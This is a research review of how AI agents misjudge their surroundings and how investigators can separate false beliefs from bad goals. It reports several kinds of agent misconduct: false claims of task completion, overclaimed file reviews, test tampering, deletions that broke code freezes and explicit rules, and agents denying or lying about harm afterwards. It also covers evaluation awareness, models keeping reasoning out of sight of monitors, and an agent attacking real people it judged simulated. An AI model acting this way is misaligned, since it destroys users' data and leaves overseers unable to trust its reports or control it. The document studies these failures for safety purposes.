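| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The agents' confidence fell as runs went on, but by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 a quarter of the way through to 0.19 at three quarters, but its AUROC stayed near 0.53. Claude's AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, so by the later stages neither could do much better than guess which runs were failing. Only Gemini got better at this, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64, though it remained far too confident.

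Seeing the finished patch did not help either. Agents that reviewed the patch had an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, each slightly lower than for agents that had seen only the task. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts reviewers from how hard the problem was.

Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks gave less than a 30% chance. The models also tended to make the same errors. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A second opinion from another model may therefore add little.

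Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a patch failed after a one-line change that added a field to a list in a library catalogue. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs read further, found that a later function would still drop the field, and gave it 25%. For Claude and Gemini, the new instruction lowered confidence more on failed tasks than on successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. GPT became more pessimistic about failed and successful tasks alike. Correcting GPT's original estimates against known results lowered its ECE to 0.01, but such a correction cannot improve its ranking of tasks.

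These models are about a year old, and the reviewers could read the code but not run it, because the researchers did not want them to see the test results. An agent that can run its own tests might judge its work better, provided it runs them. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of real AI research tasks, describes an agent that called its pipeline "in strong state" when its average return was about 17, against a baseline of 3,395. The agent had made optimistic predictions after changing code or launching jobs, without first checking the results. That case comes from a single transcript, although *ResearchGym* reports subtler versions in many other runs. When intermediate results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or the length of training and keep the same approach.

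### False reports that a task is complete

Researchers can also check whether a task is finished when an agent says it is. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines "false success" as an agent claiming to have completed a task when the state of the software it was using shows otherwise. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate personal apps, the study compared agents' claims with the apps' databases. Among agents designed to signal explicitly when they had finished, 75.8% of failures were false successes. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89% within each benchmark.

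The typical AppWorld case was a failure of state tracking, in which the agent read data from the apps and then reported a change it had never made. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success, because agents declared themselves finished after little exploration. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, agents sounded equally confident whether or not their actions had worked. Other language models acting as judges often mistook false successes for real ones, because they treated confident wording, or a long and complicated series of actions, as a sign of success. Much simpler statistical classifiers detected false successes reliably within each benchmark.

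A false report of success may not reflect a false belief, since some agents had the correct information available when they made one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. A claim of a full review contradicted the agent's own record of which files it had opened. The agent may have lost track of that record, or it may have written a typical completion report without consulting it. Asking the agent neutrally which files it had read, much as Ren and colleagues did in their test of honesty, would help to distinguish these explanations.

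Whether a report counts as false also depends on what it is compared with. *MCAIR* (2026) compares the agent's final report with what the agent's own record supports, which measures whether the agent reported its evidence fairly. The AppWorld comparison uses the database, so it measures whether the agent was right. If a command prints "saved" but saves nothing, an agent that reports success has made a false statement by the AppWorld standard but a faithful one by *MCAIR*'s. An agent can therefore cause harm through a mistaken belief even when it reports its evidence fairly.

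### Is this real or a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that someone is testing it. Most research treats it as a threat to the validity of tests. It also involves a judgment about the state of the world, like judging whether a storage volume is used in production. An agent that mistakes a real system for a simulated one may do things it would never knowingly do to a real system.

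In 2025, Needham and colleagues built the first dedicated benchmark, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They asked nine leading models whether each transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts. It also refines the method, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, selected to maximise that model's performance, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

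An AUROC of 0.89 means that the model would give a higher score to a random evaluation than to a random piece of real use 89% of the time. The model could still mistake real use for evaluation, because the AUROC doesn't reflect a tendency to answer "evaluation" that affects both kinds of transcript equally. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, using two questions for each. On average, about half the answers were "evaluation". This may be partly because the questions mentioned evaluation, so the result is weak evidence about what an agent assumes when nobody asks.

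In the same experiment, the judgments depended partly on which model had been the assistant. Sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the assistant scored 0.41 on average, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models, whichever model was judging. The main reason was the assistant's writing style, which has nothing to do with whether a user was real.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider unprompted whether it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined the two separately in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, using scenarios where models acted as research assistants in an AI laboratory. Their employer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), later tested models including Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. AISI found that, when asked, every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use.

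Unprompted suspicion of being tested is now very common, at least in some tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) examines how far overseers can still track what agents are doing. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts or answers.

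The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the possibility of a test, not how well it could tell tests from real use. All of those runs were tests, so a model that suspected a test everywhere, including while working for real customers, would have scored 100%. To judge whether the suspicion is accurate, we also need to know how often it occurs in real use. For example, a model that labels 90% of tests and 20% of real sessions as tests has an AUROC of 0.85. If half of its sessions are tests, 82% of its "test" labels will be correct, but that falls to about 4% if only one session in a hundred is a test.

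A model's written suspicions are also an incomplete record of what it has recognised. According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with about 6 minutes for models it had tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the article, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down will leave less evidence of what it believed about its surroundings.

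For Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated audits. In 43% of them, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little detail on how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. The 43% figure also doesn't measure accuracy, because these situations, too, were all tests.

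Even a model that correctly recognises a test may be wrong about what the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models doing long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it a correct or an incorrect purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

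A model may also correctly believe that it is being tested but wrongly believe that the people or systems it can affect are simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated a security evaluation in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the task, after reasoning that they were simulated. Knowing that it is in an evaluation is therefore not enough for an agent to decide whether to go ahead. It needs to estimate separately whether each system or person that its next action would affect is real.

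### How a training history of simulations could bias the estimate

Developers train agents largely on practice tasks with simulated websites, companies and users. An agent could learn that almost everything it meets is simulated, which would be correct during training and wrong after release.

As an illustration, suppose that an agent has learned prior odds of 1 to 99 that a system is real. It then finds evidence that is 20 times likelier to turn up on a real system than on a simulated one, such as a security certificate that checks out. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

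(1/99) × 20 = 20/99, so P(real) = 20/119 ≈ 17%

The agent has read the evidence correctly but still thinks the system is probably simulated. If it had started from even odds, the same certificate would have made it 95% confident that the system was real. Starting from 1%, it would need evidence about 100 times more likely on a real system than on a simulated one to reach 50%. Two independent pieces of evidence, each 20 times more likely on a real system, would bring it to 80%. They would raise its confidence much less if it assumed that a good simulation would include both.

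The odds in this example are invented, and it is unclear whether language models have a prior like this. They are trained on large amounts of human text before they practise any tasks, so their expectations need not match the share of simulations in their later training. Some evidence suggests that training affects how readily they suspect a test. Li and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system card, note that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it recognised an evaluation rose from 20% to 80% during its training. The speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that some alignment training of OpenAI's o3 at least doubled its evaluation awareness. Either change could have happened because the model became better at recognising tests, rather than because it assumed more strongly that every situation is a test.

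In September 2026, after its models had attacked real systems during security exercises, Anthropic searched the training of Mythos 5 for episodes in which the model called reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour acceptable because its surroundings were simulated. It found them in about 0.025% of episodes, mostly in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. In some of those tasks, faults in the simulation made the intended solution unavailable. This low rate counts only bad behaviour that the model excused in this way, and a model could also learn to expect simulations from the far larger number of episodes in which it behaved well. But training is unlikely to fully explain the attacks, because fresh copies of Mythos 5 with the same training took most of the same evidence as signs of a real system when they saw it piece by piece.

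A prior of this kind would also explain an agent's beliefs better than its actions. The 1% prior and the 17% chance after the evidence are both well above the 0.1% threshold in the deletion example, so an agent that weighed the harm correctly would stop even if it believed that it was probably in a simulation. The same evidence would leave the chance below 0.1% only if the agent started by thinking that fewer than one system in about 20,000 was real.

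## What do incident records say about how often agents do harm by mistake?

No public record supports an overall estimate of how often AI agents do harm by mistake. In many reported incidents the agent was plainly wrong about its surroundings, in many it broke a rule its user had set, and in some it did both. None of the main collections sorts incidents by whether a false belief or a bad goal caused them, and the way each collection gathers incidents would distort such a count.

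### Four deletions

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the agent correctly determined that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it tried to create a new folder and move the files there instead. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. The Windows "move" command renames a file if the destination doesn't exist, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before. Slashdot reported that only the last file survived.

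The agent falsely believed that the new folder existed. There is no sign that it disregarded an instruction. Losing the files defeated the task, so even an agent that cared only about the task would have stopped had it known the folder was missing. Checking for the folder before moving the files would have been enough to prevent the loss.

Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, lost a production database in July 2026 after asking GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page records that the agent ran the project's tests and then emptied the table of users to clean up. The project's settings listed the live database's address as the test database, so the agent emptied the live table. This looks like a false belief based on a wrong label, and the entry mentions no broken instruction. Checking the address against the live site's, or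 looking at the table's contents, would probably have revealed the mistake. Later that month, a Claude Opus 5 agent ran a command with a live database's address instead of a disposable copy's, and the software deleted all 22 tables.

The Replit deletion of July 2025 is harder to classify. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the production database anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, and that the company was starting to separate development and production databases automatically. The agent may therefore not have realised that its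 development work could reach live data. But the freeze covered any change, so deleting a test copy would have broken it too. A false belief about which database it was using could explain how serious the loss was, but not why the agent ignored the freeze.

Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline, with a test suite that used the production database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs. In a control version, where the tests used a temporary database, no records were lost in 15 runs. This shows that the shared database was dangerous, but not that the agents were unaware it was shared, because the tests in the control version could not have damaged live data whatever the agent believed. The instructions in the rebuilt project stated that the tests and the live site shared a database. The researchers' account of the original incident, in which the agent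 ran the tests, is also a reconstruction, and the agent may have done something else.

The Replit agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, which was wrong. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made this up or not known about the recovery options. The statement alone doesn't show whether the agent was lying or had another false belief.

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the database and the backups stored with it in a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the agent was working in the staging environment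 when it found that its credentials didn't match. It searched for others, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the production database. Railway later recovered the data from its own backups and changed its system to delay deletions.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying", according to The Tech Outlook. It had guessed that a deletion in staging would not affect production. According to the AI Incident Database, it also admitted breaking an explicit rule against running destructive commands without the user's approval. If this explanation is accurate, the agent had a false belief about the volume, but the rule applied in staging too, so that belief doesn't excuse breaking it. Guessing about an irreversible deletion also looks more like recklessness than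 an honest error, since the agent could have looked up what the volume was for or asked Crane.

Better information might well have prevented the losses at Replit and PocketOS, but following the user's instructions would also have prevented them. A count that assigns each incident only one cause leaves out part of the explanation for these two.

### METR's 44 deliberate incidents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, The Decoder reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* page lists 44 incidents from this work and scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five involved both. In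 five, the agent's efforts could have fooled the user even on closer inspection, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

METR included only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. An honest mistake, such as the Gemini CLI deletion, doesn't qualify however much damage it does. The collection therefore shows that agents sometimes overstep knowingly, but its count of 44 doesn't measure how often they do so relative to how often they make mistakes.

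The incidents aren't a representative sample of deliberate misbehaviour either. Eighteen came from METR's own capability tests. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked out the most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Companies taking part in the assessment shared the last two anonymously. A company that publishes detailed accounts of its models' failures will look worse here than one that publishes nothing. METR also warns that many public accounts are harder to interpret because they give very little information. In a brief description, an agent that wrongly thought it had permission could seem to have exceeded its scope deliberately.

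### What other collections record

General databases record what happened and who was harmed, but usually little about why the agent acted. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that combines Gupta's lost files with a security flaw that could let attackers steal data. According to the entry, the event qualifies as an incident because an AI system "malfunctioned", which could cover a false belief, a faulty command or a bad goal.

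*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events made public between 2022 and 2026, with fields for who acted, how independently the agent was working and what triggered the event. It includes 92 safety failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which harmed someone. Those 92 could include both honest mistakes and knowing disregard for harm, because the absence of an attacker shows only that nobody else caused the agent to misbehave.

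*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and allowed each report to have several causes. The largest category of model error was "wrong goal", with 76 reports, but this category is broader than a bad goal in the decision theory sense. Some of its agents deleted files when asked to archive them, and may have misunderstood the request. Others changed a test so that faulty code would pass, and probably understood the request well enough. The study has no separate category for false beliefs about the world.

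In 38 of the same study's reports, the agent ignored an instruction. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, the text available to it, when the software condensed a long session, so the agent couldn't have knowingly disregarded it. This loss of an instruction seems to have happened to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, whose OpenClaw assistant deleted more than 200 emails after she told it to suggest deletions without carrying them out. But according to the incident's title in the AI Incident Database, the agent acted "despite stop commands", which the lost instruction wouldn't explain.

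Wang, Alam and colleagues come closest to counting causes. They assigned each of 199 incidents one main cause, the one nearest to the agent's decision. Most of the 199 were demonstrations by researchers, tests by AI companies or attack campaigns, but 72 caused harm in ordinary use, and 62 of those had no attacker. The table shows the four most common causes among the 72. The other 11 had different causes, such as malicious software or instructions hidden in a web page.

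| Cause | Incidents | What the agent did | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | Acted on the wrong system, file, recipient or amount | Whether it was confident or guessing |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | Took a high-impact step without the approval or limits a human process would require | Whether it foresaw the harm |
| Goal overreach | 10 | Left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a restricted environment | Whether it thought it had permission |
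| Instruction disregard | 7 | Broke an explicit rule | Whether it still had the rule in its context |

The "wrong target" incidents, 32% of the total, don't measure the share of harm caused by mistaken beliefs, because an agent can act on the wrong target for other reasons. In the deletion example, Agent A was sure it had found a test copy and Agent C knew there was a 5% chance it hadn't, but both deleted the wrong volume. Lack of skill can also lead an agent to the wrong target. In July 2026, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent deleted most of the files in Matt Shumer's home folder after a helper agent got the folder's path wrong in a clean-up command. It may have known exactly what it was supposed to delete.

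The labels are also uncertain. Two AI models assigned them, and a third settled disagreements. One researcher checked 30 incidents and agreed with every label, but when a model labelled the 72 again without seeing the earlier answers, it chose the same cause for only 55. The other 17 outnumber the incidents in either the goal overreach or the instruction disregard category. Some incidents fit more than one label. The Replit deletion broke a code freeze, which the labelling guide gives as an example of instruction disregard, but the researchers attributed the deletion to the shared database when they reconstructed it.

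The researchers also tested causes directly, using 208 harmful runs from their reconstructions. They returned to the first harmful step in each run and had the same model choose again, five times with the record unchanged and five times after each of several edits. In 53 runs, a warning that named the danger and its consequences at least halved the rate of harm, whether it came early or just before the step. The researchers classed these as cases where the agent "never saw the hazard". In 42 others, the agent took the harmful step at least four times out of five, and no edit halved the rate, even a warning just before the step. They classed these as cases where the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of the 42.

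This is close to asking whether the agent would have acted if it had known the facts. But a reckless agent like C would also stop once a warning removed its doubt, so the 53 may not all be innocent mistakes. A model that ignored a warning wasn't necessarily indifferent, because it may not have understood the warning. The researchers chose and built the reconstructions used in these runs, and one run can have several causes, so the ratio of 53 to 42 doesn't carry over to real incidents.

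### Tracing several causes at once

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which trace a chain of causes back from the final error instead of choosing a single cause. Its framework has three parts. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent did given these factors, and are the causes closest to the harm.

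Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into four kinds. An agent may fail to notice something, fail to understand what it means, choose badly or carry out its choice badly. The first two kinds roughly correspond to mistaken beliefs about the state of the world, and the last to a lack of skill. The third includes giving priority to the wrong goal, but also misreading what the user wants and failing to consider alternatives, so a bad choice doesn't necessarily mean the agent has a bad goal. Ezell and colleagues use these categories to describe observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that agents think like people.

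Applied to PocketOS, it gives several causes:

- **System factors:** Cursor's protections against destructive commands did not stop the deletion, and the rule in the agent's instructions did not prevent it either.
- **Contextual factors:** The agent could reach a token with permission to delete production data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the database.
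- **Cognitive errors:** By its own account, the agent assumed without checking that the deletion would affect only staging. It then chose to delete the volume without asking, which broke the rule.

These causes may need different remedies. Railway could delay deletions without knowing anything about the agent's beliefs, and PocketOS could restrict the token. The public accounts don't show whether the model itself needs better judgment about its surroundings or more respect for its instructions.

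To answer it, an investigator would need a log of everything the agent read and did, in order, and its reasoning before the deletion. The log would show whether any earlier output had identified the volume as production, and whether the rule was still in the agent's context. The reasoning might show whether the agent had considered the danger, though Ezell and colleagues caution that what a model writes doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision. They also ask developers to keep the exact version of the model and its settings so that investigators can rerun the incident. They ask for a record of the tools too, including their permissions, errors, and state before and after the incident. At PocketOS, that record would show what the token allowed and what information Railway's system gave the agent about the volume.

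Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as a case study. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They say Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or may have recognised them and complied anyway. Only the first would be a mistake about where the commands came from. They couldn't tell from public information alone which had happened.

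Two other recent classifications don't separate mistaken beliefs from bad goals. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies harm by the intentions of the person or company that deployed the agent. Harm is "unintentional" if they didn't want it, even if the agent pursued a goal of its own, so the category includes both the Gemini CLI deletion and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. This is useful for tracing an agent to its owner, which is the paper's subject. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents by how the interaction between agent and user broke down, and by how much the agent did between points of human involvement. This helps to identify what the user could have seen, stopped or undone, but not whether the agent misread its surroundings. The framework of Ezell and colleagues is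 the most useful of the three for explaining a deletion, provided that someone has kept the logs.

### Why the counts can mislead

People are more likely to report some kinds of harm than others. Suppose that agents cause 900 harms by mistake and 100 because of their goals. If people report 5% of the mistakes and 45% of the goal-caused harms, an incident database will contain 45 of each. Mistakes could also be overrepresented, since people easily notice a missing database but may not notice that an agent faked a test result. In the reports studied by Zhong and colleagues where the timing was known, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately, but harm that nobody notices doesn't get reported.

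The figures depend heavily on where the reports come from. Kumar and colleagues found that 24% of the 336 records in their registry in which a generative AI system had acted involved real harm rather than a demonstration. Leaving out the ten largest sources raised this to 40%. They conclude that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates, because it doesn't record how many agents were running or how often nothing went wrong. The same problem affects trends. Wang, Alam and colleagues found 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but this may be because more people were using agents or reporting incidents, not because agents had become more error-prone.

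Some reports are also wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name, and found two that contradicted their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Most accounts lack the details that would show what the agent believed. Wang, Alam and colleagues note that public reports seldom include the agent's earlier conversation or the last output it read before the harmful step. Without these, an investigator can't tell whether the agent overlooked a warning, misunderstood it or never received one. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't indicate whether any safeguards worked. Companies may also have deleted the relevant logs, or agreed with a customer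 not to keep them.

The agent's own explanation is poor evidence of whether it did harm by mistake. Zhong and colleagues found that, where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and lied in 11%. Some of what they counted as lies may have been false beliefs, since they include made-up recovery steps. In the reconstructions by Wang, Alam and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. An omission or denial could mean that the agent didn't know what it had done, or that it was hiding it.

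A full apology isn't necessarily more informative. Gemini CLI told Gupta that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", but this was a guess made after the files had disappeared. The PocketOS agent wrote its confession when Crane asked why it had deleted the database, and by then it knew the data was gone. "I guessed" is a plausible explanation, but an agent that had been certain, or had not considered production, could have written the same thing.

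## How can an investigator tell which of the two causes was at work?

An investigator cannot identify the cause from a single action. In the deletion example, an agent that puts the probability of production, p, at 0.01% and the harm, H, at 1,000 deletes the volume, and so does one that puts p at 90% and H at 0.5. If both had seen conclusive proof that the volume was production, the first agent would have stopped, but the second would have carried on because deleting would still have been worth 0.5 to it.

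With a language model, an investigator can test this by giving a copy of the model the same record with the proof added. But however much behaviour investigators observe, they can infer an agent's beliefs and goals from it only if they also assume something about how those beliefs and goals lead to behaviour.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what they do, usually by assuming that the person acts more or less rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases and false beliefs. Together these produce a policy, which specifies what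 the agent does in every situation.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function is compatible with any policy (what the agent would do in every situation), given a suitable planner. The planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, and it can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. So an agent that deletes production data may be a competent agent that doesn't care about the data, or a careful one with a false belief. It may even want to keep the data and reliably do the opposite of what it wants. Watching the agent for longer doesn't show which explanation is right, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

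The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as possible. These include an agent that wants nothing and just follows its policy, and one that wants each action it takes for that action's own sake. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also produces another explanation of about the same length. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the agent wanted the data kept or destroyed.

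Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones, because human biases are complicated and many attempts to find a simple rule have failed. Their conclusion does not depend on this conjecture, since the mirror image alone is enough to show that simplicity cannot identify the right explanation. People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which wants and mistakes are reasonable, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone.

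Economists have a closely related problem called state-dependent utility. Savage proved that an agent's preferences determine a unique set of probabilities, but his proof assumes that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. For a premium of $10,000 she can buy insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If money is worth three times as much to her when he is well and they can enjoy it together, the same choice implies that she thinks he has a 75% chance. An observer can't tell from her choice which probability she believes. Savage acknowledged the problem in a letter to the economist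 Robert Aumann and said he would live with it until something better came along.

Inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices can lead to large errors. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines asking a local expert who will win an election. She is sure that a certain candidate will win, but thinks the victory would be such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. She has no reason to bet on the candidate, so anyone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would misjudge her forecast.

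Tsakas sets out the general result. Take an agent with probabilities P and values u, and replace P with any other probabilities P̃ that rule out none of the same states. Then rescale the values:

ũ(outcome in a state) = u(outcome in that state) × P(state) / P̃(state)

Every act keeps the same expected value, so the agent makes the same choices. Applying this change to Agent A, which put the probability of production at 0.01% and gave the harm its full weight, produces a very different agent that still acts the same way.

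| | Agent A | Its double |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of production | 0.01% | 50% |
| Value of deleting a test copy | 1 | 2.0 |
| Value of deleting production data | −999 | −0.2 |
| Expected value of deleting | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The double is reckless. It thinks there is about an even chance that the volume is production, but it hardly minds destroying it. An investigator can't distinguish the two agents by showing them partial evidence, because the same clue multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor. Both stop once the evidence is about ten times as likely on a production volume as on a test copy. Conclusive proof also stops both, as it would stop Agent C, so the investigator can't use it to distinguish an honest mistake from recklessness.

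### Assumptions that separate beliefs from goals

One way around this is to set the agent's probability instead of shifting it. The investigator tells both agents that exactly one in twenty volumes of this kind is production and that nothing else they have seen bears on the matter. Deleting is then worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 999 = −49 to Agent A, so it stops, and 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.89 to its double, so the double deletes. Economists have used choices under stipulated probabilities in their theories since at least the 1980s, but for people such choices are mostly hypothetical. A husband can't just be told that his wife's operation has a 5% chance of success and then bet as if he believed it. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in some way like this. An investigator with a copy of a language model can write the figure into the record and see what the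 model does, but this assumes that the model believes the figure.

Tsakas proposes a different method, which uses a side question in which the agent has no stake. In the example, the paralysed man had an equal chance of receiving an experimental drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received, so her hopes don't distort her bets about the drug. If the drug affects recovery, an investigator can infer from those bets how likely she thinks recovery is.

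Suppose the agent knows that half of a company's volumes are encrypted and doesn't care about encryption for its own sake. An investigator can ask it to make two bets on whether this volume is encrypted, one that counts only if the volume is production and one that counts only if it is a test copy. If its bets imply 90% and 40%, then p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.4 must equal 0.5, where p is the probability the agent gives to the volume being production, so p is 20%. But small differences in the answers can reflect large differences in p. With the 90% figure unchanged, an agent that puts production at 5% should give about 48% for test copies, and one that puts it at 0.1% should give about 50%. If a model's answers vary by a few points from one phrasing to the next, the investigator couldn't tell which side of the safe threshold it was on.

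A third approach fixes the goal and infers the belief. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people whose actions look clumsy because they misunderstand how their surroundings respond. The researchers assumed that a person in situation s chooses action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The sum runs over all available actions, and Q is how well the person expects an action to turn out, given the goal and their beliefs about what the action does. An action whose Q is 2 higher than another's is about seven times as likely. The researchers gave people tasks with known goals, then searched for the beliefs that made their actions most probable.

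Even when an investigator knows someone's goal, watching them do one task isn't enough to work out their beliefs. If someone steers towards a flag, their actions fit the belief that every movement of the controls leads straight to the flag. Reddy and colleagues dealt with this by requiring the same beliefs to explain the person's actions in several tasks, and by assuming that those beliefs were not too far from the truth.

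They tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and their actions were best explained by a belief that the game was slower than it was. The researchers then used software to replace each action with one that would produce the result the player seemed to expect. The rate of successful landings rose significantly, and players' average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

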